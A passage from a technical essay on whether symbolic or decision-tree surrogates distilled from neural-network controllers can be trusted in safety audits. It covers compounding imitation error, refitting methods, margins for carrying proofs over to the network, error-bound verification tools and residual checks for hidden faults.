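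These are worst cases, and the theorem doesn't always apply. It assumes that the learner doesn't know the system's dynamics and can't consult the expert, but an auditor with the network and a simulator has access to both. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation works when the expert's runs are spread widely enough over the states. The effect of small errors also depends on the task. In *So, Tell Me About Your Policy*, Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli (2025) fitted linear imitators to networks on two standard tasks and observed that small errors quickly add up to failure when balancing a pole, but have little effect when a car has to rock its way out of a valley.

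### Three tasks with the same terms

In October 2026, *SD-DPC* reported a direct test of distilled equations on three simulated tasks. In the first, a pump and a valve keep the liquid in two connected tanks at levels that change over time. In the second, a force brings to rest a Van der Pol oscillator, which would otherwise settle into a steady cycle. In the third, a point moves in a plane around a circular obstacle to a target on the far side.

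Four controllers attempted each task from 500 starting scenarios that nobody had used in training:

- An optimiser computed the best actions separately for each scenario, with exact knowledge of the system.
- A neural network with two layers of 32 units learned by minimising the task's cost over simulated runs.
- A sparse equation learned in the same way as the network, without imitating it.
- A distilled equation used exactly the terms that the directly trained equation had kept, with coefficients from a least-squares fit to the network's actions.

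The two equations have the same terms, so any difference between them comes from the coefficients. The loss in the table is the mean squared distance from the target late in the run, in thousandths.

| Task | Terms | | Optimiser | Network | Trained equation | Distilled equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two tanks | 6 | Loss | under 0.001 | 0.144 | 0.012 | 0.209 |
| | | Violations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
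| Oscillator | 3 | Loss | under 0.001 | 41.0 | 49.9 | 96.8 |
| | | Violations | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Obstacle | 12 | Loss | 0 | 0.298 | 4.75 | 62.6 |
| | | Violations | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 60.8% |

An audit needs to compare the columns for the network and the equation distilled from it. On the tanks, the equation's loss is 1.5 times the network's, mostly because the equation settles slightly off the target level. On the oscillator, it is 2.4 times the network's, though losses there varied so much between scenarios that the averages are uncertain. On the obstacle task, it is 210 times the network's.

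The distilled equation also hit the obstacle in 304 of the 500 scenarios, while the network never did. The obstacle has a radius of 1.5, and in the worst case the equation passed within 0.8 of its centre. An auditor who studied this equation instead of the network would have rejected a controller that passed every test. The directly trained equation crossed the obstacle's edge only once, by a few thousandths, but it contains the same twelve terms, so comparing the two equations by their terms would have shown no difference.

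Total control effort doesn't distinguish them either. It averaged 12.07 for both equations and 12.00 for the network, so the distilled equation would be within 1% of the network if they were compared on effort alone.

The measured imitation errors show compounding. The distilled equation's actions differed from the network's by at most 0.08 on states the network visited, but by up to 0.35 on states the equation itself visited. Validating the equation only on held-out states from the network's runs would have missed the larger difference.

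Even an error of 0.08 was too large for this task. Each action is the distance the point moves in one step, so an error of 0.08 puts the point 0.08 out of place, and the network's tightest path cleared the obstacle by about 0.02. Good controllers often run close to a limit because the shortest or most efficient path lies there, and a very small imitation error is then enough to cross it. The proofs discussed later deal with how much clearance would have made the equation safe.

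The test may understate how well a distilled equation can imitate the network. The equation used the terms that were best for a different purpose, and a library chosen for imitation might have done better. The fit used plain least squares on the network's own runs, without the added noise and ensembles of *SINDy-RL*. The error of 0.08 was also moderate, since the average step was only about 0.12 long. The obstacle result therefore shows that a moderate error can lead to a collision without any sign of it in the terms or the effort.

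### When the surrogate does better than the network

An auditor shouldn't take an equation to be a good surrogate just because it earns at least as much reward as the network it imitates, as an experiment in *SINDy-RL* shows. The researchers kept training a swing-up network past the point where they would normally have stopped. Its performance in the full simulator got worse, and its control became unstable near the upright position. They then distilled it into a cubic polynomial. From 15 slightly different starts, the polynomial balanced the pole stably and consistently, and its median return was about 20% higher than the network's.

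The cubic probably missed the network's fault because the fault was too local or too abrupt. Least squares kept the broad shape of the policy and left the fault in the residual. *SINDy-RL* presents this result as a strength of the method, which is fair if the equation is going to control the machine. But it could seriously mislead an audit of the network. An engineer who analysed the polynomial would have found a stable controller and might have proved it stable, but the proof would not have held for the network.

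This surrogate would have easily passed a test that only required its return to be no lower than the network's. A gap of 20% in either direction is a disagreement that needs an explanation. In this case the researchers also ran the network itself, and its runs were clearly unstable. Both controllers earned much less than the normally trained pair, which would have been a further warning to anyone who had that pair for comparison.

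Equal returns would not show that the surrogate behaves like the network, because two controllers can earn the same reward and still respond differently to, say, a hard knock. An auditor has to apply the knock to both controllers to see whether their responses match.

Evidence from finance shows that small errors can change results even when they have little chance to compound. In *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?*, Zernikov (2026) trained networks to hedge stock-index options. Each day the network chose a hedge ratio between 0 and 1, the amount of the index to sell short against each option. Symbolic regression then turned each year's network into a short formula. Over nine test years, the formulas' ratios had an average correlation of 0.995 with the networks' ratios and differed from them by an average of 0.021.

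When Zernikov traded with both the formulas and the networks, the formulas earned significantly more reward in four years and significantly less in one, 2022. The 2022 formula fitted its network more closely than any other year's did, with a correlation of 0.999 and an average error of 0.012. Smoothing the networks' outputs changed the ratios by only 0.006 on average, but it also shifted the reward significantly in three of the years.

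In these tests the trades don't move the market, so an error on Monday has no effect on Tuesday's prices. The timing of errors still matters, because the profit or loss from a wrong ratio is the error multiplied by that day's move in the index, and the reward penalises only losing days. An average error over all days gives a quiet day the same weight as a crash.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a similar gap between fidelity and performance in ordinary prediction. On medical insurance cost data, a neural network reached an $R^2$ of 0.87 against the true costs, and a linear model trained on the same data reached 0.78. A linear surrogate of the network had a fidelity of 0.92, measured as $R^2$ against the network's outputs, but its $R^2$ against the true costs was 0.67, lower than that of the linear model trained directly on the data. The surrogate missed a small part of the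 network's behaviour, which included whatever made the network more accurate than a linear model.

Eshbaugh's second dataset, on house prices in California, resembles the over-trained network. Training used districts with middle incomes, where the surrogate had a fidelity of about 0.65 and predicted prices less accurately than the network. In the richest tenth of districts, the surrogate's fidelity was almost the same, but it predicted prices more accurately than the network, whose error had nearly doubled. The fidelity score did not reflect the network's loss of accuracy. These are not control tasks, and linear surrogates are cruder than cubic ones, but the arithmetic of $R^2$ is the same in both settings.

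Research on language models had already found this problem. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024; first released in 2023) trained small models to match nested brackets and simplified parts of their internals. One simplified version made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns but often failed on new ones, where the original remained almost perfect. A different simplification did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than any in training. A simplified version that closely matched the original on familiar inputs could therefore lead researchers to underestimate or overestimate the original's performance elsewhere, depending on the simplification method.

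### Refitting on the states the surrogate visits

Defenders of distillation have a good reply to compounding error. If the surrogate goes wrong on states it was never fitted to, the analyst can collect those states and fit it again. Ross and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Applied to a symbolic surrogate, it works like this:

1. Run the network, record the states and its actions, and fit a surrogate.
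2. Run the surrogate and record the states it visits.
3. Ask the network what it would have done at each of those states.
4. Add these states and actions to the data, refit, and go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of rounds, keep the surrogate that does best in validation.

On the simplified pole, one round is enough to recover the network's formula. When the surrogate $12\,\theta$ controls the pole and the pole starts to fall, its motion approaches $\omega = 2\theta$. The original data lacked these states, and the network outputs $28\,\theta$ there. If the new surrogate has the form $a\,\theta + b\,\omega$, fitting the original runs requires $a - 2b = 12$ and fitting the new ones requires $a + 2b = 28$. The only solution is $a = 20$ and $b = 4$, which is the network's own formula.

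In general, Ross and colleagues prove that after enough rounds at least one of the fitted policies costs at most

$$u\,T\,\varepsilon_N + \text{a constant}$$

more than the expert over $T$ steps. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best policy of the permitted form on the states collected in all the rounds, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the network can recover from a bad push within a few steps, $u$ is small, and the extra cost grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square. If one bad push is enough to drop the pole, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the guarantee is no better than before.

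Bastani and colleagues addressed this weakness with VIPER, which refits in the same way but gives more weight to states where a mistake would be expensive. The weight is

$$\tilde\ell(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $V(s)$ is the reward the network can expect from state $s$ onward, and $Q(s,a)$ is what it can expect if it first takes action $a$. When even the worst action would do little harm, the weight is close to zero. VIPER produces decision trees, which choose an action through a series of yes-or-no questions about the state. On the cart and pole and on two versions of the video game Pong, trees with fewer than 1,000 nodes earned the same perfect reward as the networks. They were about a tenth the size of the trees that DAgger produced. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that even VIPER's trees are not the best possible trade-off between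 size and performance.

The same weights would work in a sparse regression, where the analyst multiplies each squared residual by $\tilde\ell(s)$ before summing. This would help with errors like those in the hedging study, which caused harm on a few important days. The weights require an estimate of $Q$, which only some training methods produce.

Both algorithms must query the network throughout. Dispoto and colleagues point out that they therefore cannot be used by anyone who has only a fixed set of recorded runs, such as an outside auditor who has the developer's logs but no access to the network. Their method uses recorded data and weights the imitation by how much each action matters for the return. On the pole, its return was higher on average and steadier than that of plain imitation. Simchowitz and colleagues' result still applies to such an auditor, because weighting cannot add states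 that are missing from the recordings.

Refitting can't add terms to the library. The guarantee contains $\varepsilon_N$, which stays large however many rounds the analyst runs if no formula of the permitted form matches the network on the collected states. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) makes this objection to VIPER, noting that the extracted tree performs poorly when a tree can't approximate the expert well. A cubic surrogate of the cylinder network would still have too wide a strip of weak commands after any number of rounds. Refitting looks more promising on the obstacle task, where an equation with the same twelve terms but other coefficients got past the obstacle in 499 of 500 scenarios, so the terms can at least express a safe path. But the benchmark fitted the distilled equation only once, so it is uncertain whether refitting would have brought it close enough to a network that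 clears the obstacle by 0.02.

Refitting has another limit for an audit, because it collects states that the surrogate visits. The over-trained swing-up network wobbled near the upright position and its surrogate didn't, so later rounds would mostly have added states from smooth, successful balancing. Step 5 can make this worse if "best" means the highest return, because it then selects for surrogates that have lost the network's faults.

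An auditor can guard against this by choosing the fitted surrogate that agrees best with the network and running both controllers from the same starting states. The audit should report the residuals on the network's states separately from those on the surrogate's states, as *SD-DPC* does with 0.08 and 0.35. A single average could hide the larger errors on the surrogate's own path among thousands of states from the network's path where the surrogate is accurate.

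## Does a safety proof about the surrogate hold for the network?

A safety proof about the surrogate also holds for the network if two conditions are met. The auditor needs a limit on the surrogate's worst-case error that holds at every state either controller can reach, and the surrogate must satisfy the safety property by enough margin that an error of that size can't violate it. A proof that the surrogate keeps the cart 30 centimetres from the end of the track may therefore hold for the network, but a margin of one millimetre is almost certainly too small, however well the equation fits.

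### How far two runs can drift apart

*SD-DPC* gives a formula for the margin. Suppose the surrogate and the network start from the same state, and let $F(s,u)$ be the state one step after a controller applies action $u$ in state $s$. The formula needs five numbers, each valid over a region that contains both runs:

- $\varepsilon$ is the worst-case error, the most by which the two controllers' actions differ at any one state.
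- $L_u$ is the most the next state can change per unit of change in the action.
- $L_x$ is the most the next state can change per unit of change in the current state.
- $L_\pi$ is the most the surrogate's action can change per unit of change in the state.
- $\delta$ is the largest one-step error in the model of the machine that the proof uses.

Mathematicians call limits on steepness such as $L_u$, $L_x$ and $L_\pi$ Lipschitz constants.

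Let $d_t$ be the distance between the two runs after $t$ steps. One step later, the existing gap has grown by at most a factor of

$$a = L_x + L_u L_\pi,$$

because the machine can stretch it by $L_x$, and the surrogate would act differently at the two states, which adds up to $L_u L_\pi$. The network also departs from what the surrogate would do at the network's own state, which adds at most $L_u\varepsilon$, and the error in the model adds at most $\delta$. Together,

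$$d_{t+1} \le a\,d_t + L_u\varepsilon + \delta.$$

Since both runs start from the same state, $d_0 = 0$. One step gives $d_1 \le \delta + L_u\varepsilon$, two steps give $d_2 \le (\delta + L_u\varepsilon)(1 + a)$, and in general $d_t$ is at most

$$e_t = (\delta + L_u\varepsilon)\sum_{k=0}^{t-1} a^k .$$

We can write the safety property as $h(s) \ge 0$, where $h$ might be the cart's distance from the stop. If $h$ changes by at most $L_h$ per unit of change in the state, and the surrogate's run has $h \ge L_h e_t$ at every step, then the network's run has $h \ge 0$ at every step.

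The value of $a$ matters far more than the size of the error. With a perfect model ($\delta = 0$), $L_u = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, each step adds at most 0.005. After 50 steps, the runs can be about 0.05 apart if $a = 0.9$, 0.25 apart if $a = 1$, and about 5.8 apart if $a = 1.1$. The bound never exceeds 0.05 when $a = 0.9$, however long the run, but it doubles about every seven steps when $a = 1.1$.

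*SD-DPC* acknowledges that $a$ is typically above 1, which makes the bound very conservative over long runs. This is partly because the formula adds sizes and ignores directions. If the next state is $x + u$ and the controller applies $u = -0.3\,x$, any gap between two runs shrinks by 30% per step. But with $L_x = 1$, $L_u = 1$ and $L_\pi = 0.3$, the formula gives $a = 1.3$.

An analyst can avoid this by bounding the whole closed-loop step at once, which gives 0.7 here. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) does something similar for networks by training each controller together with a way of measuring distance under which any two runs provably draw closer. This guarantee corresponds to $a < 1$, so errors stop accumulating.

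### The margin on the obstacle task

*SD-DPC* uses the formula to explain why an equation distilled from a safe network hit the obstacle. It considers whether the equation inherits the network's safety. An auditor usually wants to infer the network's safety from the equation's, which requires the same margin.

In that task, $h$ is the squared distance from the obstacle's centre minus the squared radius. Outside the obstacle it changes by at least 3 per unit of distance, so $L_h \ge 3$. An action moves the point directly, so $L_u = 1$. The two controllers' actions differed by up to 0.35 on the states the equation visited. The margin needed to cover even one step is therefore at least

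$$3 \times 1 \times 0.35 = 1.05.$$

The network's closest pass had $h = 0.06$, which put it within 0.02 of the obstacle's edge. It would have had to stay about 0.3 away.

The 0.35 difference occurred at states the network never visits. The derivation uses the difference between the actions only at the states of one of the two runs, so the 0.08 measured on the network's own states could replace 0.35. That would lower the required margin to 0.24, which is still four times what the network had.

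### Treating the error as a disturbance

Often, a better way to carry a proof over is to treat the surrogate's error as a disturbance, which doesn't require the drift formula. At every state in the region, the network's action equals the surrogate's action plus some $w$ no larger than $\varepsilon$. The network's run is therefore one of the runs the surrogate could produce if its action were continually disturbed by up to $\varepsilon$. If the auditor proves that all these disturbed runs are safe and that none leaves the region where the error limit holds, the network is safe too. Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* for neural networks that approximate a machine's equations of motion. They prove a limit on the approximation error and then treat the error as a bounded disturbance.

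The simplified pole from earlier, with $\ddot\theta = 16\,\theta - u$, shows how much this can gain. Suppose the surrogate is $\hat u = 20\,\theta + 4\,\omega$ and the network's force is always within 0.5 newtons of it. Under the network, the pole then obeys

$$\ddot\theta = -4\,\theta - 4\,\omega - w, \qquad |w| \le 0.5.$$

If the pole starts upright and at rest, no choice of $w$ can tilt it beyond $0.5/4 = 0.125$ radians, about seven degrees, or push its angular velocity above 0.19 radians per second. So the auditor has to establish the half-newton limit only for tilts and angular velocities in those ranges. For the same pole with 100 actions per second, the drift formula gives $a \approx 1.29$ and a bound of more than two billion after one second.

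The proof about the surrogate supports a weaker conclusion about the network. The surrogate returns the pole to upright, but the network might constantly push half a newton too hard in one direction, which would leave the pole leaning permanently at 0.125 radians (about seven degrees). With an error of half a newton, we can still conclude that the pole stays within eight degrees of vertical, but not that it returns to vertical.

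The method also rules out the earlier surrogate $12\,\theta$. The pole is unstable under this surrogate, so even a tiny disturbance can topple the pole, and there is no safety proof to apply to the network.

Control engineers sometimes build in the margin beforehand. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) starts with a controller that recomputes its best plan at every step, and designs it to tolerate disturbances up to a chosen size. It then derives how densely the training data must cover the states for a neural network to imitate the controller within that limit. The network inherits the controller's safety and stability without a separate check. An auditor rarely finds such a margin in an existing network, and the obstacle network, for example, was not designed to tolerate imitation errors.

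### Finding the largest error

All of this assumes that $\varepsilon$ is known. Sampled residuals alone give only a lower bound on it. Adding a Lipschitz constant for the residual also gives an upper bound, because the constant limits how fast the residual can grow between samples.

Scale each of $m$ inputs to run from −1 to 1, divide each into $p$ equal parts, and compute the residual at the centre of every cell. No state is further than $\sqrt m/p$ from a centre. If the residual has Lipschitz constant $L_r$, then everywhere in the region

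$$|\pi(s) - \hat u(s)| \;\le\; \text{largest residual at a centre} \;+\; L_r\,\frac{\sqrt m}{p}.$$

With $L_r = 10$ and a tolerance of 0.1 for the last term, $p$ must be at least $100\sqrt m$. For two inputs, that means 142 cells per input and about 20,000 points, which a computer can evaluate in a moment. The cart's four inputs require 1.6 billion points. Six inputs require 245 cells each, or about $2\times10^{14}$ points, which would take nearly seven years to evaluate at a million points a second.

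The constant is easy to get for the surrogate but hard to get for the network. The surrogate's constant can be calculated from its coefficients and the maximum slope of each library function, which is 3 for $\sin 3x$. *SD-DPC* computed upper bounds of 18.4, 16.0 and 0.32 for its three sparse controllers, while the steepest slopes it found on a dense grid were 12.0, 9.4 and 0.19. The simplest method for a network is to multiply the largest stretching factors of its layers. Three layers that can each stretch their input by a factor of 5 give a constant of 125, even if the network's slope never exceeds 10. An overestimate of that size multiplies the number of grid points needed by about 156 with two inputs and by nearly four million with six.

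If a network has only one input, an analyst can check every value of it instead of relying on a Lipschitz constant. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) trains small networks on 100 points from a fourth-degree polynomial, then compares each network with the polynomial at every 32-bit floating-point number between −2 and 3, just over two billion values. The result also accounts for rounding, which proofs in exact arithmetic usually leave out. With two inputs, there would be more than $10^{18}$ combinations to check.

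Solvers offer a way around the grid. An SMT solver (the letters stand for satisfiability modulo theories) searches for values that make a logical formula true and can sometimes prove that none exist. To check a surrogate, the analyst asks it for a state $s$ in the region with

$$|\pi(s) - \hat u(s)| > \varepsilon.$$

If no such state exists, the limit holds over the whole region. If the solver finds one, the analyst can examine the network and refit the equation at that exact state.

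Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, run this loop on networks that learn which states a system can reach. The learned function should satisfy a known equation, and the solver looks for places where the function violates it by more than a set amount. They retrain on new points near each counterexample until the solver finds no more. During training they penalise the largest loss in each batch as well as the average. Their worked example has only two state variables, position and velocity. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* also notes that exact methods struggle with many state variables and deep networks.

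Bound propagation is faster but less exact. It passes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and computes limits that the output can't exceed, though these may be loose. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on a leading tool of this type. alpha-beta-CROWN returns certified limits as numbers and as linear functions of the input, and an analyst could use it to bound the difference between a network and its surrogate.

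### Perfect agreement, refuted

An example from language models shows why it is worth searching the whole domain even when the data contain no disagreement. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) studied small circuits, parts of a language model that carry out one narrow task. One circuit decides whether a single or a double quotation mark should close a piece of text. Somani fitted a small neural network to the circuit's behaviour, wrote a short program to explain it, and used a solver to check whether the program and the fitted network ever disagree.

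The program agreed with the circuit on every example used to choose the program, but the solver found a counterexample three symbols long, a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks. For that input, the circuit chose a single quotation mark and the program chose a double one. For a similar task with brackets, the solver proved that the program was right on every input in the domain.

The successful proof is about the fitted network. It applies to the circuit only because the two agree on every input in a finite domain small enough for a computer to list. A controller's states form a continuum, so a computer can't check them one by one. An auditor would instead need a proven bound on the error between the surrogate and the network.

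### Polynomials that carry their own error

Verification researchers had been replacing networks with polynomials for years before anyone distilled policies with SINDy, and their polynomials come with the error limit attached. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, used Bernstein polynomials. For a function $f$ of one input between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree $d$ is

$$B_d(x) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} f\!\left(\tfrac{k}{d}\right)\binom{d}{k}x^k(1-x)^{d-k}.$$

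The factors that multiply the values of $f$ are never negative and add up to 1, so the polynomial is an average of those values, with the most weight on grid points near $x$. There is no regression and no threshold. If $f$ has $m$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, and Lipschitz constant $L$, the error is at most

$$\frac L2\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^m \frac1{d_j}},$$

where $d_j$ is the degree in input $j$. The guarantee holds for any such function, including networks with kinks, but it is weak. With $L = 10$ and two inputs, an error of 0.1 takes degree 5,000 in each. ReachNN therefore uses polynomials of degree 1 to 3 in its tests and gets a much tighter limit from a grid and a Lipschitz constant, as described above.

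It then computes every state the system could be in, one control step at a time:

1. Draw a box around all the states the system may have reached so far.
2. Build a Bernstein polynomial of the network over that box and compute its error limit $\varepsilon$.
3. Compute where the machine can go if the action is the polynomial's value plus anything between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.
4. Repeat from the new set of states.

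The true runs always lie inside the computed sets, for the same reason as in the disturbance argument. On one two-state test system with a network of 20 units per hidden layer, a polynomial of degree 1 in each input matched the network to within 0.001, and the method proved in 53 minutes that the system reaches its target within 35 steps. For a tanh network on the same system, the error limit was 0.012, and the method couldn't settle the question. The test systems have only two to four states, in large part because of the grid.

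Two years later, Huang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *POLAR*, removed the grid over the full state. POLAR uses Taylor models. A Taylor model of a function is a polynomial $p$ together with an interval $I$ such that

$$f(x) \in p(x) + I \quad\text{for every } x \text{ in a stated box.}$$

Taylor models can be added and multiplied like numbers, with their intervals widening to cover the error in the polynomials. POLAR passes one through the network layer by layer. Each unit's activation function takes a single number, so POLAR only has to bound the error of approximating it in one dimension, however many states the machine has.

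A ReLU unit returns zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through unchanged. For inputs between −1 and 1, its Bernstein polynomial of degree 2 is $\big(\tfrac{x+1}{2}\big)^2$, which is never below the unit's output and exceeds it most at $x = 0$, by 0.25. If the polynomial is lowered by 0.125, a band of ±0.125 around it encloses the unit's output across this interval, including at the kink.

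POLAR computed 50 control steps for a simulated quadrotor with 12 states in 21 minutes. An earlier Taylor-model tool needed more than five hours for the first three steps, and its intervals diverged at the fourth. The size of the starting set still seriously limits POLAR. Widening that set eightfold in every direction made the computation take nearly five times as long and increased the error interval on one state about 600-fold.

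Later work extends both lines. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) bounds the reachable states of a six-state quadrotor controlled by a network with two layers of 32 units. Its second-order bounds are tightest on small regions. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) uses Chebyshev polynomials instead.

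In *BernBRS*, Albool and Shoukry (2026) use Bernstein polynomials as the network's activation functions and work backwards from an outcome, such as a fall, to the states that lead to it. They applied this to a simulated running robot with 17 state variables. Their certificates cover a version of the robot with its motion linearised along a recorded run, and they say that these are no guarantee for the original simulator. The gap between the linearised version and the simulator is the $\delta$ of the drift formula, and it remains even if the two controllers match perfectly.

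Albool and Shoukry's other example is closer to a surrogate audit. They distilled the last part of a small language model into a network with Bernstein activations, which gave the same prediction as the original on 99.2% of test sentences. They then swapped single words in 43 sentences and proved that the distilled network kept its answer for 6,320 of the 6,321 substitutions. The original model kept its answer for all 6,321. They decline to call this a guarantee for the original, since the test covers only those words. That caution is justified because nobody has bounded the difference between the two models.

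### Adding an error interval to a sparse fit

The sparse surrogates described so far have no such interval. An analyst could compute one afterwards with a solver or a Taylor model, and the surrogate's part of the calculation would be simple because it has few terms.

The result may be weak, because a sparse surrogate is one equation for the whole operating range. ReachNN can reach an error of 0.001 with a polynomial of degree 1 because it fits a new one to every small box of states. A single cubic has to fit all the boxes at once, so its error is large where the network's output changes sharply. For the cylinder network, whose control law is almost pure switching, the error reaches nearly half the command range. If the proof allowed a disturbance of that size everywhere, the action near the switch could be almost anything, and the auditor would have to prove the flow safe there under practically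 any controller.

The tools that can bound the surrogate's error can often check the network itself. ReachNN and POLAR use polynomials to prove something about the network, then discard them without anyone needing to read them. An auditor who has such a tool and wants only the proof has little reason to use a sparse equation, which adds an error that the margin must cover. The equation is worth using if the argument depends on its form, as in the pole example, where solving a short differential equation by hand gave the worst lean.

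### When only an agreement rate is known

For controllers that choose from a list of actions, analysts usually know how often the surrogate and the network agree, and have no worst-case error. An agreement rate also gives a bound. Both controllers follow the same run until the first step at which they choose differently. If they disagree at a share $\varepsilon$ of the network's steps, the chance of at least one disagreement in $H$ steps is at most $H\varepsilon$. So if the surrogate causes an accident with probability $\hat p$, the network does so with probability at most

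$$\hat p + H\varepsilon.$$

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, applied this bound to a team of five simulated drones that move on a 20-by-20 grid, exchange messages and try to capture three targets within 200 steps. They distilled each drone's network into a decision tree and passed the trees to a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of an event from a complete description of a system. The checker found a 0.3% probability of a collision, well under the permitted 1%.

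The trees agreed with the networks on 97.9% of decisions, so $\varepsilon = 0.021$. With $H = 200$, the bound on the networks' collision probability is 4.2. This is uninformative, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge, because no probability exceeds 1. To keep the bound under 1%, the trees could disagree with the networks at most once in about 29,000 decisions. A strict count would allow even fewer disagreements, because five drones each make a decision at every step and any of them can be the first to depart from its tree.

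Farooq and Iqbal then ran the networks themselves for 10,000 simulated episodes and compared the results with the model checker's.

| Property | Trees (model checker) | Networks (simulation) |
|---|---|---|
| Some drones collide | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones keep their minimum separation | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Team captures all targets in time | 43.8% | 48.2% |
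| Drones coordinate a capture | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The three safety figures differ by at most 0.6 percentage points, while the task-completion figures differ by up to 4.4, because hardly any of the disagreements between the surrogate and the network could have led to a collision. About 68% of them occurred where a drone had at least three others within communication range, and only 7% occurred when another drone was close enough to hit. The bound must still treat every disagreement as a possible collision.

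This result is encouraging and suggests that the worst-case formula is far too pessimistic for many real controllers. But the evidence that the networks are safe comes from the simulation, which measured their collision rate directly and which an auditor could have run without distilling the networks. The model checker's 0.3% isn't a strict upper limit even for the trees, because the calculation estimates neighbouring drones' behaviour from recorded runs. Farooq and Iqbal do not claim that it is one.

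The trees would be more useful for questions that nobody has simulated, such as what happens when all the drones start in one corner. The model checker can recalculate the probabilities for new starting positions without new trees. But the agreement between trees and networks was measured with drones starting at random positions across the grid. Starting them all in one corner would put them in the crowded states where most of the disagreements occurred, and closer to a collision.

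## Would an auditor notice what the surrogate leaves out?

An auditor who has only the equation and an average fidelity figure will often miss what the surrogate leaves out. The auditor can find most large omissions by querying the network further, but the right query depends on why the surrogate omits the behaviour.

### Three causes of omission

A surrogate can omit some of the policy's behaviour because no combination of the library's functions reproduces it, because the analyst never sampled the states where it occurs, or because the fitting procedure deleted the terms that described it.

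| Cause of the omission | Residuals at the fitted states | Check that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the library's span | Large in places, and the full library explains none of them | Plot the residuals, or fit a different kind of model to them |
| States not sampled | Possibly zero everywhere | Query the network at states chosen in another way, or search for the largest residual |
| Terms deleted for sparsity | Usually small on average, and the full library explains part of them | Fit the full library to the residuals |

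An auditor can check for deleted terms with one more regression. Plain least squares leaves residuals orthogonal to every function it used, so fitting the same functions to those residuals returns only zeros. A nonzero coefficient therefore means that thresholding deleted a term or a ridge penalty shrank one. For the cart whose five forces follow $-0.90\,x - 0.05\,x^3$, the one-term surrogate was $-1.07\,x$. Fitting $x$, $x^2$ and $x^3$ to its residuals gives $0.17\,x - 0.05\,x^3$, and adding this to the surrogate recovers the original force law. Any residual left after this second fit is outside the span of the fitted functions.

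Deleting a term is most dangerous when the term acts in only a few states. *ORCAID* (Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues, 2026) approximates a policy by a short list of rules, each with a linear formula for one region of states. It drops an input from a formula if the input's coefficient is tiny, or if dropping it raises the mean squared error by less than a set amount. Suppose a policy on the interval from −1 to 1 applies a force of $-x$ and, beyond $x = 0.95$, adds $-20\,(x - 0.95)$ to brake before a stop at $x = 1$. Removing the braking term raises the mean squared error by only 0.008 and leaves $R^2$ at 0.98, so a test based on average error could easily delete it. But at the stop, the policy pushes with a force of 2, while the shortened formula predicts 1.

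### A fault in one state out of a thousand

Now take a policy with a much narrower fault:

$$\pi(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } 0.899 \le x \le 0.901,\\ -x & \text{elsewhere on } [-1, 1].\end{cases}$$

The surrogate is $\hat u = -x$. It matches the policy exactly at 99.9% of states and is off by about 1.9 at the rest, so its mean squared error is $0.001 \times 1.9^2 \approx 0.0036$. The policy's actions have a variance of about a third, which makes $R^2$ about 0.99. An auditor who saw only this $R^2$ would have no reason to suspect that the policy sometimes pushes hard in the wrong direction.

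An auditor who draws 3,000 states at random expects three of them to fall in the fault. The chance that none does is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{3000} \approx 0.05.$$

In that case every residual is zero and the measured $R^2$ is exactly 1. But if even one state falls there, the largest residual is 1.9, in a policy whose actions should never exceed 1 in size. An auditor should therefore report the largest residual and the state where it occurred, along with the average.

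With one input, a grid does better than random sampling, because 1,001 evenly spaced points can't miss an interval 0.002 wide. If the fault is this narrow in each of four inputs, it fills one part in $10^{12}$ of the region, and an auditor needs three trillion random states for a 95% chance of hitting it. If it is narrow in only one input and spans the full range of the others, 3,000 random states are still enough.

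A fault this small can still do a lot of damage in a closed loop. Suppose the action sets the speed at which $x$ changes, and the controller acts 1,000 times a second. From a start at 0.95, $x$ falls until it enters the fault, which pushes it back up. This cycle repeats indefinitely, keeping $x$ near 0.901. The controller gets stuck this way from every start above 0.899, about 5% of the whole range, while the surrogate returns $x$ to zero from all of them. An auditor who runs both controllers from 60 random starts has less than a 5% chance of missing the fault, about the same as with 3,000 single queries. Runs are more efficient because each one passes through many states. But if the auditor starts every run between −0.5 and 0.5, $x$ never gets near the fault, however many runs there are.

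### What the residuals show

Ebers, Steele and Kutz (2023), in *Discrepancy Modeling Framework*, treat the gap between a model and its data as information about what the model lacks. In the physical systems they model, strong sensor noise can hide the missing part. An auditor doesn't have that problem, because a policy's outputs are exact.

The simplest check is to plot the residuals against each input. For the switching controller $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ and its best cubic fit, the residual jumps from about −1 to 1 at $x = 0$, then falls to −0.23 at $x = 0.65$ and rises to 0.375 at $x = 1$. Anyone who sees this plot will suspect a switch, which they would not have suspected from the $R^2$ of 0.86. For the policy with the narrow fault, the plot is a flat line with perhaps three points far above it.

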